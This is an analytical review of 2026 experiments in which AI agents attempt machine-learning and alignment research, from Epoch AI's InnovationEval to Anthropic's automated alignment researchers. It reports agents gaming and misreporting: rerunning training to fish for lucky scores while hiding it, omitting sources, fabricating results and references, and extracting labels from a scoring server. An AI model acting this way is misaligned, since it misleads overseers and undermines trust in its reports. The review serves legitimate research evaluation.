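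Two training runs with the same settings usually end with slightly different scores, because training involves random choices. In one of Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, the scores of repeated runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.4 points.

Suppose an agent invents a method that does nothing, so its true score is 41.2%, the same as the existing method's. The agent runs it ten times and gets these scores:

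40.1, 42.6, 41.0, 39.5, 41.9, 43.1, 40.6, 42.0, 41.3, 39.9

The average is 41.2%, as expected. But if the agent reports only the best run, the method seems to have gained 1.9 points, a quarter of SDPO's improvement. More compute makes the problem worse because it allows more runs. With a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the best of ten runs will be about 2.0 points above the average, and the best of 50 about 2.9 points.

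Rerunning the winning version would usually expose the error, since the new score is as likely to fall below 41.2% as above it. Giving the existing method the same number of tries would also make the comparison fair. Hübotter and colleagues do some selection too. On the science questions, they report the highest accuracy each method reached within the time limit, for both GRPO and SDPO, so luck can help both.

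Taking the best of many attempts caused less trouble on RE-Bench, where a GPU program that runs fast once will normally run fast again. Repeating short training runs also takes little compute. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports scores from 200 runs of each solution in the CIFAR speedrun test. The fastest solution trains in under two seconds, so its 200 runs take about six minutes. Two hundred runs at 24 GPU-hours each would take 4,800 GPU-hours, more than an agent's whole budget in Epoch AI's test. A few repeats would still catch many lucky results, but the agent has to be willing to use compute on a test that will probably lower its score.

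### What the agents disclosed

Both agents did the opposite. When they struggled to make progress, they reran near-identical training and benefited from the random variation. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the metrics, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

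The agents also described their methods in detail without making clear how little those methods contributed. They barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their reasoning showed they had relied on it. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A reader could therefore check every sentence, find little to correct, and still wrongly believe that the agent had invented something useful. Epoch AI's researchers had to check the results themselves, which took some of the human time that an automated researcher is supposed to save.

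Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, but they are unsure how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. METR (2026) had already detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

### Agents that knew the answer

By the time Epoch AI finished its report, developers had released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Their more recent training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both models showed signs of having memorised its details. Epoch AI therefore couldn't use them to test whether an agent could invent the method, only whether it could make the method work. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper's text and had it try the task again.

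| Agent | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on a generous reading |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | About 2% of SDPO's gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised | Highest score, but short of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised | Gave up on its version of SDPO and fell short |
| Claude Fable 5 | Given the paper | Fell short of SDPO |

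The agents fell short of SDPO even when they knew how it worked, so they had trouble carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it. The two attempts by Fable 5 give the cleanest comparison of results with and without that knowledge, because the model is the same in both, whereas Astra and Sol also differ in general ability.

Astra built its method from a partial version of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its submission, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. It then presented a different change as its main innovation, though that change contributed little to its score.

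Hübotter and colleagues' own experiments show that a correct idea can easily look like a bad one, depending on how it is implemented. If the teacher changes freely along with the student, training eventually breaks down and accuracy peaks at 36.1%, which is worse than GRPO. Keeping the teacher fixed raises the peak to 48.8%, and letting it change slowly raises it to about 50%. After 60 training steps, the model scored 48.3% when the teacher's hints included both the error message and a correct solution, but 39.9% when they included only the error message.

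Testing the idea on a small model can also mislead. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026), a later paper that combines SDPO with GRPO, points out that SDPO's guidance is only as good as its teacher. A small model makes a poor teacher, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. An agent that tried SDPO on a very small model to save computing could therefore reject it only because of the model's size.

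Fable 5.1 may have made a mistake of this kind. After a failed experiment, a researcher has to decide whether the idea is wrong or she implemented it badly. This takes judgement, even though it comes up during engineering.

The follow-ups are an imperfect test of implementation because the task asked for a novel technique, which gave an agent that recognised SDPO a reason not to submit a faithful copy. Falling short of SDPO's published score despite having the paper is still a real failure, but people also struggle to reproduce papers from a written description, as the human attempts on PaperBench showed.

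### A hard target and only two attempts

Epoch AI compared the agents with SDPO, a human success it chose afterwards. Many researchers look for better post-training methods, and most presumably don't find anything as good. Comparing one agent's attempt with a successful paper is a little like comparing one training run with the best of fifty.

The total labor and compute behind the human work are also unknown. The SDPO paper has eleven authors, and papers rarely list every abandoned idea. Its main comparison on science questions and tool use covers 30 combinations of task, model and training method. At 24 GPU-hours each, running every combination once would take 720 GPU-hours, not counting repeats, tuning or failed ideas. The agents' 3,000 GPU-hours were therefore a substantial budget, but the researchers may have used more.

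A fairer comparison would give skilled people the same starting method and computing budget, with no internet access, and count how many found an improvement as large as SDPO's. Many would probably fail. InnovationEval is therefore good evidence that these agents can't be relied on to produce a strong paper's result on demand, but much weaker evidence that they are worse at this than a typical researcher.

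The main test also consists of only two attempts, each by a different model. If each attempt had a 10% chance of matching SDPO, both would fail 81% of the time. A 10% success rate could be valuable to an AI company that could pay for many attempts and tell which ones had worked, though the misleading write-ups would make the successes harder to identify.

SDPO is only one method, and other targets might give different results. Some improvements come mostly from careful tuning, which agents do well, while others need an idea further from existing work than SDPO. Any new method with a similar gain would have counted as a success, so an agent didn't have to rediscover SDPO.

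Each published target is also useful only for a short time, as Astra and Fable 5.1 showed. Testers can avoid this by using research that isn't public yet. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* took its questions from two unpublished papers. Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat InnovationEval, though its *Our latest work* lists no second round between early November and 3 December 2026.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research. They also call progress exceptionally fast and say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. This is plausible, given how quickly agents have improved on automatically scored tests, but one round of InnovationEval can't show how fast they are getting better at invention. Astra's higher score doesn't show this either, because Astra probably already had the answer.

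## Agents given the research questions of two unpublished papers

Epoch AI's agents had to invent a new method, and a program could score the result. Most research questions can't be scored by a program. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the papers' authors, who knew the questions best, to grade the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their findings.

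### Problems with benchmarks and peer review

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test how well agents decide which hypotheses are worth testing, what evidence would settle a question, and when to abandon an approach and start again. Benchmarks such as RE-Bench and PostTrainBench never require an agent to make these decisions.

Blind peer review does cover them, and some developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences. One of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But peer review is a noisy measure. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

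Developers can also generate many papers cheaply and announce only the acceptances, so one accepted paper is weak evidence of how reliably a system does good research.

Researchers who have spent months on a question are much harder to fool than a reviewer with a few hours. Their findings also aren't online yet, so an agent can't look them up or have memorised them. But each test takes days of an expert's time. Kirgis and colleagues regard the method as a complement to benchmarks and peer review, not a replacement.

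### The two questions

The first question is about AI safety and came from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. Language models have fairly stable patterns of behaviour, or personas, which affect, for example, how readily a model cheats on its training tasks. The team asked whether researchers can break a persona down into separate traits, then measure and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits can be adjusted independently, and a test of whether they affect a behaviour the agent had not trained for.

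The second question came from a team led by Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto and concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. A hospital could give TabPFN the records of 1,000 patients with known diagnoses, and it would predict diagnoses for new patients from their records without further training. But if the new patients differ from the old ones, its accuracy may drop without anyone noticing. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy drops, without using the new patients' true diagnoses. The detector also had to use a property specific to this type of model, and not raise an alarm when the data change in harmless ways.

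The researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. They also helped set budgets they thought would be enough for real progress.

### Six days and $3,000

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model, a separate budget for GPUs, its own virtual computer and full internet access. Each agent could delegate work to subagents, which are other instances of the model with their own instructions, and check its remaining time and money at any point.

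One subagent acted as a referee. It saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, so the agent's explanations couldn't influence its review. The agents could also use three outside AI reviewing tools.

People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked the agents to rewrite their papers because the first versions were very hard to follow.

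### Good engineering, rejected papers

The agents did all the research engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and got outside reviews by email. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. This surprised the evaluation team, since nine of the eleven coauthors who answered a question about likely failures before the experiment had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

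The original researchers nevertheless rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and wrote a paper arguing that such signals offer no advantage over methods that ignore the model's internals. Nguyen knew from his own research that the signals the agent tried don't work, but he objected to drawing a general conclusion from a few failures.

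His own team had found a signal that does work. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) briefly retrain the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new data while still getting a set of familiar, labelled examples right. If the new data resemble the familiar examples, these two goals conflict, and the model's error on the familiar examples stays high. If the new data are very different, the model can meet both goals and the error falls, so an unusually low error triggers the alarm.

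The better of two versions of this detector caught at least 99% of cases in six of seven harmful shifts. It also raised false alarms more than 90% of the time on two of seven harmless ones, so the problem is far from solved. But it had the best overall balance of the 16 methods Nguyen and colleagues compared, which is enough to refute the agent's general conclusion.

The Personas agent chose five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. David Africa, who graded the paper, saw no principled reason for the choice. The agent measured traits mainly by counting words from a list, which is close to circular, since a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words. The human team's paper, *Persona Cartography* (2026), studied five traits that psychologists have long used to describe people, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. Tests for these traits already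 existed, and the team also used an AI judge that it had calibrated against human ratings.

The agents did produce some minor findings that interested the graders. One concerned emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it misbehave much more widely. The Personas agent found that training a model on only the style of such answers didn't have this effect, a result Africa had not seen in any published paper.

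### What happened during the runs

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs. The agents' early ideas were good, and both graders said these resembled their own first approaches, but the agents ran into problems when they tested the ideas.

The Personas agent set out to show that changing a model's trait would also change behaviours the model hadn't been trained on. The agent dropped the idea because an early test found no effect. Africa thought the test failed largely because the training sets were small and handmade, since these behaviours are hard to produce even in good conditions. The human team did find such effects. In *Persona Cartography*, making a model less agreeable made it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

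The agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and to try three methods. It got some basic positive results from the first method, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It tested mostly on real datasets that it had shifted artificially, and used naturally shifted data only near the end. The detector it recommended scored 0.76 on the artificial shifts but 0.60 on the natural ones (0.5 is no better than chance).

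Both agents worked through their ideas from most to least ambitious and rejected them too early, so each was left with its least interesting one.

Neither agent seriously changed course after the first day. When the Personas agent compared its method with a rival one on the same training budget, the result overturned its paper's main claim, but the agent kept the project and changed the claim. The TabPFN agent ran out of approaches with more than 100 hours left and spent them building the case for a negative result. The set-up may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had failed.

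The referee subagent warned the agents about many of the problems that the human graders later raised, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It told the TabPFN agent that six failed statistics don't show that no better one exists, which was essentially Nguyen's objection. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but had little substance. The referee had listed the serious faults among many small ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

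The agents left most of their money unspent. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its $3,000, and the TabPFN agent finished with about $1,770 left. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its referee had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models are poor at judging how much they can do in an hour because the models learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

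The agents also ignored explicit instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had a prepaid $60 review from refine.ink, the best of the outside tools, but only one used it.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case before the final draft. The agents that Owen and Bye tested inflated their scores with reruns. Kirgis's agents may have behaved differently because they had no score to raise. They did have a referee to please, but still gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them.

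### A lack of ideas, or stuck on the first one

The coauthors disagree about why the agents failed. The paper describes a lack of creative problem-solving, but some coauthors see faulty reasoning. Others see "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agents committed to a view early and could no longer take in evidence against it.

Restarting with a cleared memory should help an agent that is locked in, whereas an agent that has run out of ideas will probably produce the same ones again. The agent's good early hypotheses suggest lock-in. But Africa observed during the run that its hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one, which looks more like a shortage of ideas.

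Kirgis and colleagues could test this by restarting an agent several times, each time giving it only a list of the approaches that had already failed. The agents could have done something similar by having a subagent start afresh, but they rarely did. Fresh attempts helped on RE-Bench, although a program could pick the best attempt there.

### Whether the scaffold was to blame

OpenClaw had a bug that crashed sessions, and the team's fix made the agent start a new session from its project files. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. Each time, the agent lost some of what it had been keeping track of, which could easily make it forget a page limit. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, mentions an outside expert who thought a scaffold with tighter constraints would solve some of the problems.

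Kirgis and colleagues reply that both runs failed in the same ways even though one had almost three times as many resets. They also repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. This agent did better in finding a naturally shifted dataset, but it still ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money before it began to scale up a promising candidate.

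The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw's bug explains the main result. It doesn't rule out that a better scaffold would improve the result, because the team put less work into the Codex set-up than into the original one. Software could enforce a page limit or a minimum time for exploration. It could also force a restart after three bad reviews, which might help with lock-in. It would be harder for software to supply a better idea. After some early trial runs, the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, and the model made sweeping changes based on single examples, much as the research agents had done.

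Better models may help more. In the trial runs, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning, and its papers were so much worse that the team didn't send them to the graders. Developers have since released stronger models than the two tested, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer ones.

### Two papers and unusually close graders

Two papers are a very small sample. Both were ambitious projects aimed at a top conference, so the results are weak evidence about more routine research, such as repeating a known experiment on a new model. The test also had no human comparison. The original researchers worked for much longer than six days and used far more computing power, and plenty of good researchers would fail to write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in a week. But the main criticisms concerned the choice of data and the reasoning, and the agents had time and money left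 to fix both.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa complained that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's work, though he said he would leave this comment out of a formal review. A neutral reviewer would not have held that against the paper. The graders also coauthored the evaluation, and Stephan Rabanser was on both its core team and the team behind the TabPFN paper.

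Nguyen had another possible conflict of interest with the agent's TabPFN paper, which claimed to beat Detectron, an earlier detector that one of Nguyen's coauthors had helped create. But Nguyen called this the paper's only respectable result, so the connection doesn't seem to have hurt its score. A more generous grader might have given either paper a point or two more, but probably wouldn't have accepted either.

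Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study's design and their reading of the logs. As a precaution, twelve coauthors with varied views predicted the results before seeing any. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. The team also published the full reviews and the logs from one run, but withheld the other run's logs because the corresponding human paper was not yet public.

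### ResearchArena: checking papers against their code

Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether their AI referee was a good judge, because a referee that rejects everything would also have rejected these two papers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence from an earlier and larger experiment in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* They built ResearchArena, a simple scaffold in which agents choose a question within a given field of computer science, run the experiments and write a paper. Each of three agents wrote three papers in each of 13 fields, for a total of 117 papers that cost about $9 each.

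The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the lenient tool from the shadow evaluation, scored all the papers from their text alone. Those written by Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, averaged 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the typical human submission to ICLR, another leading conference (5.42). AI reviewers with access to the code and logs then scored the papers again, and two of the researchers checked each paper against its files.

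| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the text alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Change when reviewers saw code and logs | −0.85 | −0.42 | −0.86 |
| Papers that didn't match their code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fabricated references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Kimi Code sometimes reported results for comparisons it had never run, and readers could not have discovered this from the text. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

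They also tested the Stanford tool on 200 human papers whose ICLR decisions they knew. They judged from its reviews that it would have accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR accepted and 52% of those that ICLR rejected. An agent that used such a tool to choose its best work would discard some bad papers but keep many other bad ones. AI reviewers check papers better when they have access to the code, but they are still not reliable, because they gave credit for honest negative results that human reviewers would not have valued.

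Codex behaved most like the agents in the shadow evaluation. It was usually honest but ran experiments too small to show much. Zhang and colleagues gave it faster processors for the eight most demanding fields, but its average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26.

The honesty that Kirgis and colleagues observed may not be typical even of newer agents. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine leading agents wrote follow-ups to scientific papers, mostly outside machine learning, using unpublished directions from the scientists who wrote the originals. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the scientists' conditions. An integrity check found problems in 114 of them, most often claims about work the agent had not done or numbers that contradicted its own records.

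## Anthropic's experiments with agents doing alignment research

One of the two questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents came from AI safety, but no program could score the answer. In April and August 2026, Anthropic published two experiments on safety problems where a program can score the results. Agents outscored human researchers in both, though the humans worked under much tighter limits.

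### Learning from a weak teacher

In weak-to-strong supervision, a weaker model trains a stronger one. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better at the work than they are. A supervisor who can't reliably tell a good answer from a bad one will sometimes reward the bad one, and the model may learn to give bad answers.

In the April experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to read two chatbot answers and pick the one that people had preferred. The student learned from the teacher's labels, some of which were wrong. The score, called performance gap recovered (PGR), compared the teacher with a student trained on the correct labels and measured how much of the gap between them a method closed. If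 the teacher is right 65% of the time and the student trained on correct labels is right 85% of the time, a student that is right 70% of the time has a PGR of 0.25, and one that is right 84% of the time has a PGR of 0.95.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, points out that a student model that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would score 0. The teacher's labels show the student roughly what the task is, and the student can then do it better than the teacher because it has already learned a good deal about what makes an answer good. Training for too long can undo this, because the student starts to learn the teacher's mistakes as well.

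Researchers can calculate a PGR only because they have the correct labels and hide them from the student. If a model exceeded its supervisors, nobody would have those labels. Researchers therefore need to show that a method works on problems people can check before anyone relies on it for problems they can't.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

Wen and colleagues ran nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own computing environment, working code for several earlier methods, and a vague suggestion of where to start, such as examining the student's internals or giving some training examples more weight. The agents came up with ideas, ran experiments, posted their findings to a shared forum and reused one another's code. They didn't have the correct labels, so to test an idea, an agent sent its student's predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. There was no limit on how often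 agents could do this.

Two of the study's researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days. That took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 for the models and computing.

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the vague suggestions helped a lot. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human score. Giving the agents a fixed workflow also hurt, because it pushed them into full experiments before they had run small tests of the underlying idea.

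The human baseline was weak. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. Seven eight-hour days for two people comes to 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. At the $150 an hour Anthropic paid researchers in the August study, those hours would have cost $16,800 before any computing, so the agents weren't much cheaper overall. Nobody knows what the two researchers would have achieved with a week to try their own ideas and unlimited use of the scoring server.

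### The methods, and whether they transferred

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One, which had a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them in smaller steps. The two researchers had also tried training on the teacher's confident labels, so a fairly small change to a known method seems to have made a large difference.

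The best method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail had a PGR of 0.93 and relied much more on the student's own knowledge:

1. The agent's program searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that seemed to track which answer was better. This step needed no labels.
2. It compared that pattern's verdicts with the teacher's labels and gave more weight to the examples where they agreed.
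3. It trained the student on the weighted examples.
4. It made small random changes to the student and moved towards those that made its choices more confident and more consistent. A consistent student picks the same answer whichever one it sees first.
5. It repeated the whole process 16 times and combined the results.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, using the teacher's confidence and the student's predictions. It then trained the student on the corrected labels, used the student's new predictions to improve the estimates, and trained again.

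Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with such solutions would have. This supports Leike's hope that people can follow the work of an automated researcher at about their own level.

The researchers then applied two methods from the chat task to mathematics and programming, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They let themselves adjust settings but not change the methods. The better method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the best human-tuned result. The other method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on the student's unaided judgement, which was much poorer for code.

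In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a publicly released Anthropic model, one of the agents' methods raised the score by only half a point, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* focused on this failure. Anthropic's summary says that the trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the unreliable-witness method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the method with a PGR of 0.97 would have worked. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did a poor job of drawing out Sonnet 4's own preferences, which the method depends on, and they tried only one simple way of doing so. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

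### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues had tried to remove shortcuts from the data, but the agents found several that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the programming task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also worked out which language model had written a solution and how often that model was right.

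The server also leaked information, because an agent could change a single prediction, see whether the PGR went up or down, and work out the correct label. Agents also trained many copies of a student with different random starting points, kept the one that happened to score highest, and used it to train the next student. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

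Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected and used the chat task for the main experiment because it was the hardest to game. But the agents could check their work against the test set as often as they liked, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence, because the agents had developed that method on a different task.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents a task closer to the work of making a chatbot safer. The agents devised further training for small open-weight models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

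Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Four other agents first wrote them a survey of earlier research. Before training a model, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper, and a monitor compared the paper with the code. The agent then had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. It could not use benchmark questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Agents also had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, which prevented the April trick of working out labels one at a time.

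Between three and five benchmarks measured each failure, and the score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

gap closed = (trained model − untrained model) / (perfect score − untrained model)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closes 90%, 60% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks scores about 48%, but it would score zero if it left the third unchanged.

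| Alignment failure | Best agent method | Number of human ideas | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 5 | 0% |
| Deception | 82% | 6 | 68% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) | 79% | 3 | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 7 | 10% |
| Social bias | 60% | 4 | 0% |
| Privacy violation | 57% | None | – |
| Power seeking | 41% | 1 | 23% |
| Hallucination | 40% | None | – |
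| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | None | – |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 4 | 12% |

The human scores in the table don't account for a separate check on whether a method damaged the model's general abilities. The only human idea for power seeking failed that check.

The agents mostly refined published methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The winning version first adjusted the model's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, then trained the original model to match the adjusted one. When Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to training the model to imitate example answers, the best score on sycophancy fell from 26.4% to 4.5%, even though the agents could build any data they wanted within the rules.

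For all ten failures, the top-ranked method still beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though the largest of these had only 14 billion parameters.

### Twenty-eight researchers with one try each

The human ideas came from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and ran three times. They could use AI to search for papers and help write up the proposal, but the idea had to be their own.

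The people who proposed the human ideas could not run experiments, see a score or revise anything. The agents tried about 150 methods for a typical failure and saw how each one did on every benchmark. If a method raised scores on three benchmarks but slightly lowered the score on a fourth, the agent could fix the problem and try again, while a human idea with the same flaw scored zero. The best of 150 noisy scores will also overstate how well that method works. Chen and colleagues acknowledge all this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

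Anthropic's public summary gives more prominence to a chart for deception, in which the agents close 85% of the gap and the human researchers close 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. Two of those ideas closed 68% and 51%, so the other four must have closed almost nothing. Comparing the best agent method with the best human idea gives a much smaller lead, 82% against 68%.

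The best human and agent methods for reducing deception were also very similar. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gave without pressure. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict everything. The human proposal included safeguards against the same problem, and its author expected people to tune the settings.

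The time the agents needed is also evidence in the researchers' favour. On average, a team of five agents took 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, but 9.7 hours for deception and 14.5 for jailbreaks. The agents' early ideas for those two failures were evidently worse than the best human proposal. The agents beat it by running experiments, which the researchers weren't allowed to do.

Even so, the agents were cheap. Running five of them for 6.4 hours cost about $128 at Anthropic's figure of $4 an hour per agent, excluding compute, while one human idea could cost up to $1,200. A researcher with a reliable benchmark would have good reason to run the agents first and spend her own time on the methods that performed best.

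Chen and colleagues also tested whether the human ideas made good starting points. They gave one idea to each of 30 new runs, which got results similar to those of 30 runs that chose their own direction. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made their search more varied at first, but the variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

That seems to conflict with *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which found that people still played a pivotal role in research with agents, particularly in coming up with ideas. But that study had agents create benchmarks, a task with no score to show whether an idea is working, so a good first idea matters more. An agent trying to reduce sycophancy can start with a mediocre idea and abandon it when the score stays low.

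### What the benchmarks miss

Chen and colleagues used Petri, an open-source auditing tool, to check whether the methods worked outside the benchmarks. In Petri, one model invents a scenario and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns, and a judge scores the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used for both roles. Models trained with the agents' methods scored better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

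The improvement varied a lot, however. On prompt injection, the average audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to a perfect 1. On deception, it fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, roughly 28% of the way, though the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. The two scales aren't equivalent, but the audit suggests a much smaller gain in honesty than the benchmarks do.

A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well in the audit as the winner. The agents' later gains on the benchmarks may therefore have made little difference to the model's behaviour elsewhere. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, too few to show whether the audit scores had really stopped improving.

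The choice of benchmarks also matters a lot. When the agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, their method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two benchmarks they hadn't seen, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

A model can easily look safer by refusing more requests. In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of failure at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring method reached a safety score of 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods they rejected, 69 had the same problem. The best method they accepted scored 21.6.

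Anthropic says in its summary that the agents improved the benchmarks without degrading the models' capabilities, but the full report's appendix shows that scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These drops passed the capability check because it had too few questions to detect a loss of less than about 11 to 13 points. A later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), is worded more carefully. It drops "reliably" from the title, says that the methods "largely" preserve capability, and describes the human ideas as one-shot.

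Anthropic also lists what it didn't measure. Some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and training may have damaged abilities that nobody tested. The researchers didn't check whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters because AI companies use a lot of reinforcement learning, and a safety fix is of little use if later training undoes it.

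### Repairing an early version of Opus 4.8

In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved partway through training. The checkpoint had already learned from some safety-related examples but had not been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method.

The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is the most practically interesting result in either experiment because it concerns a large commercial model.

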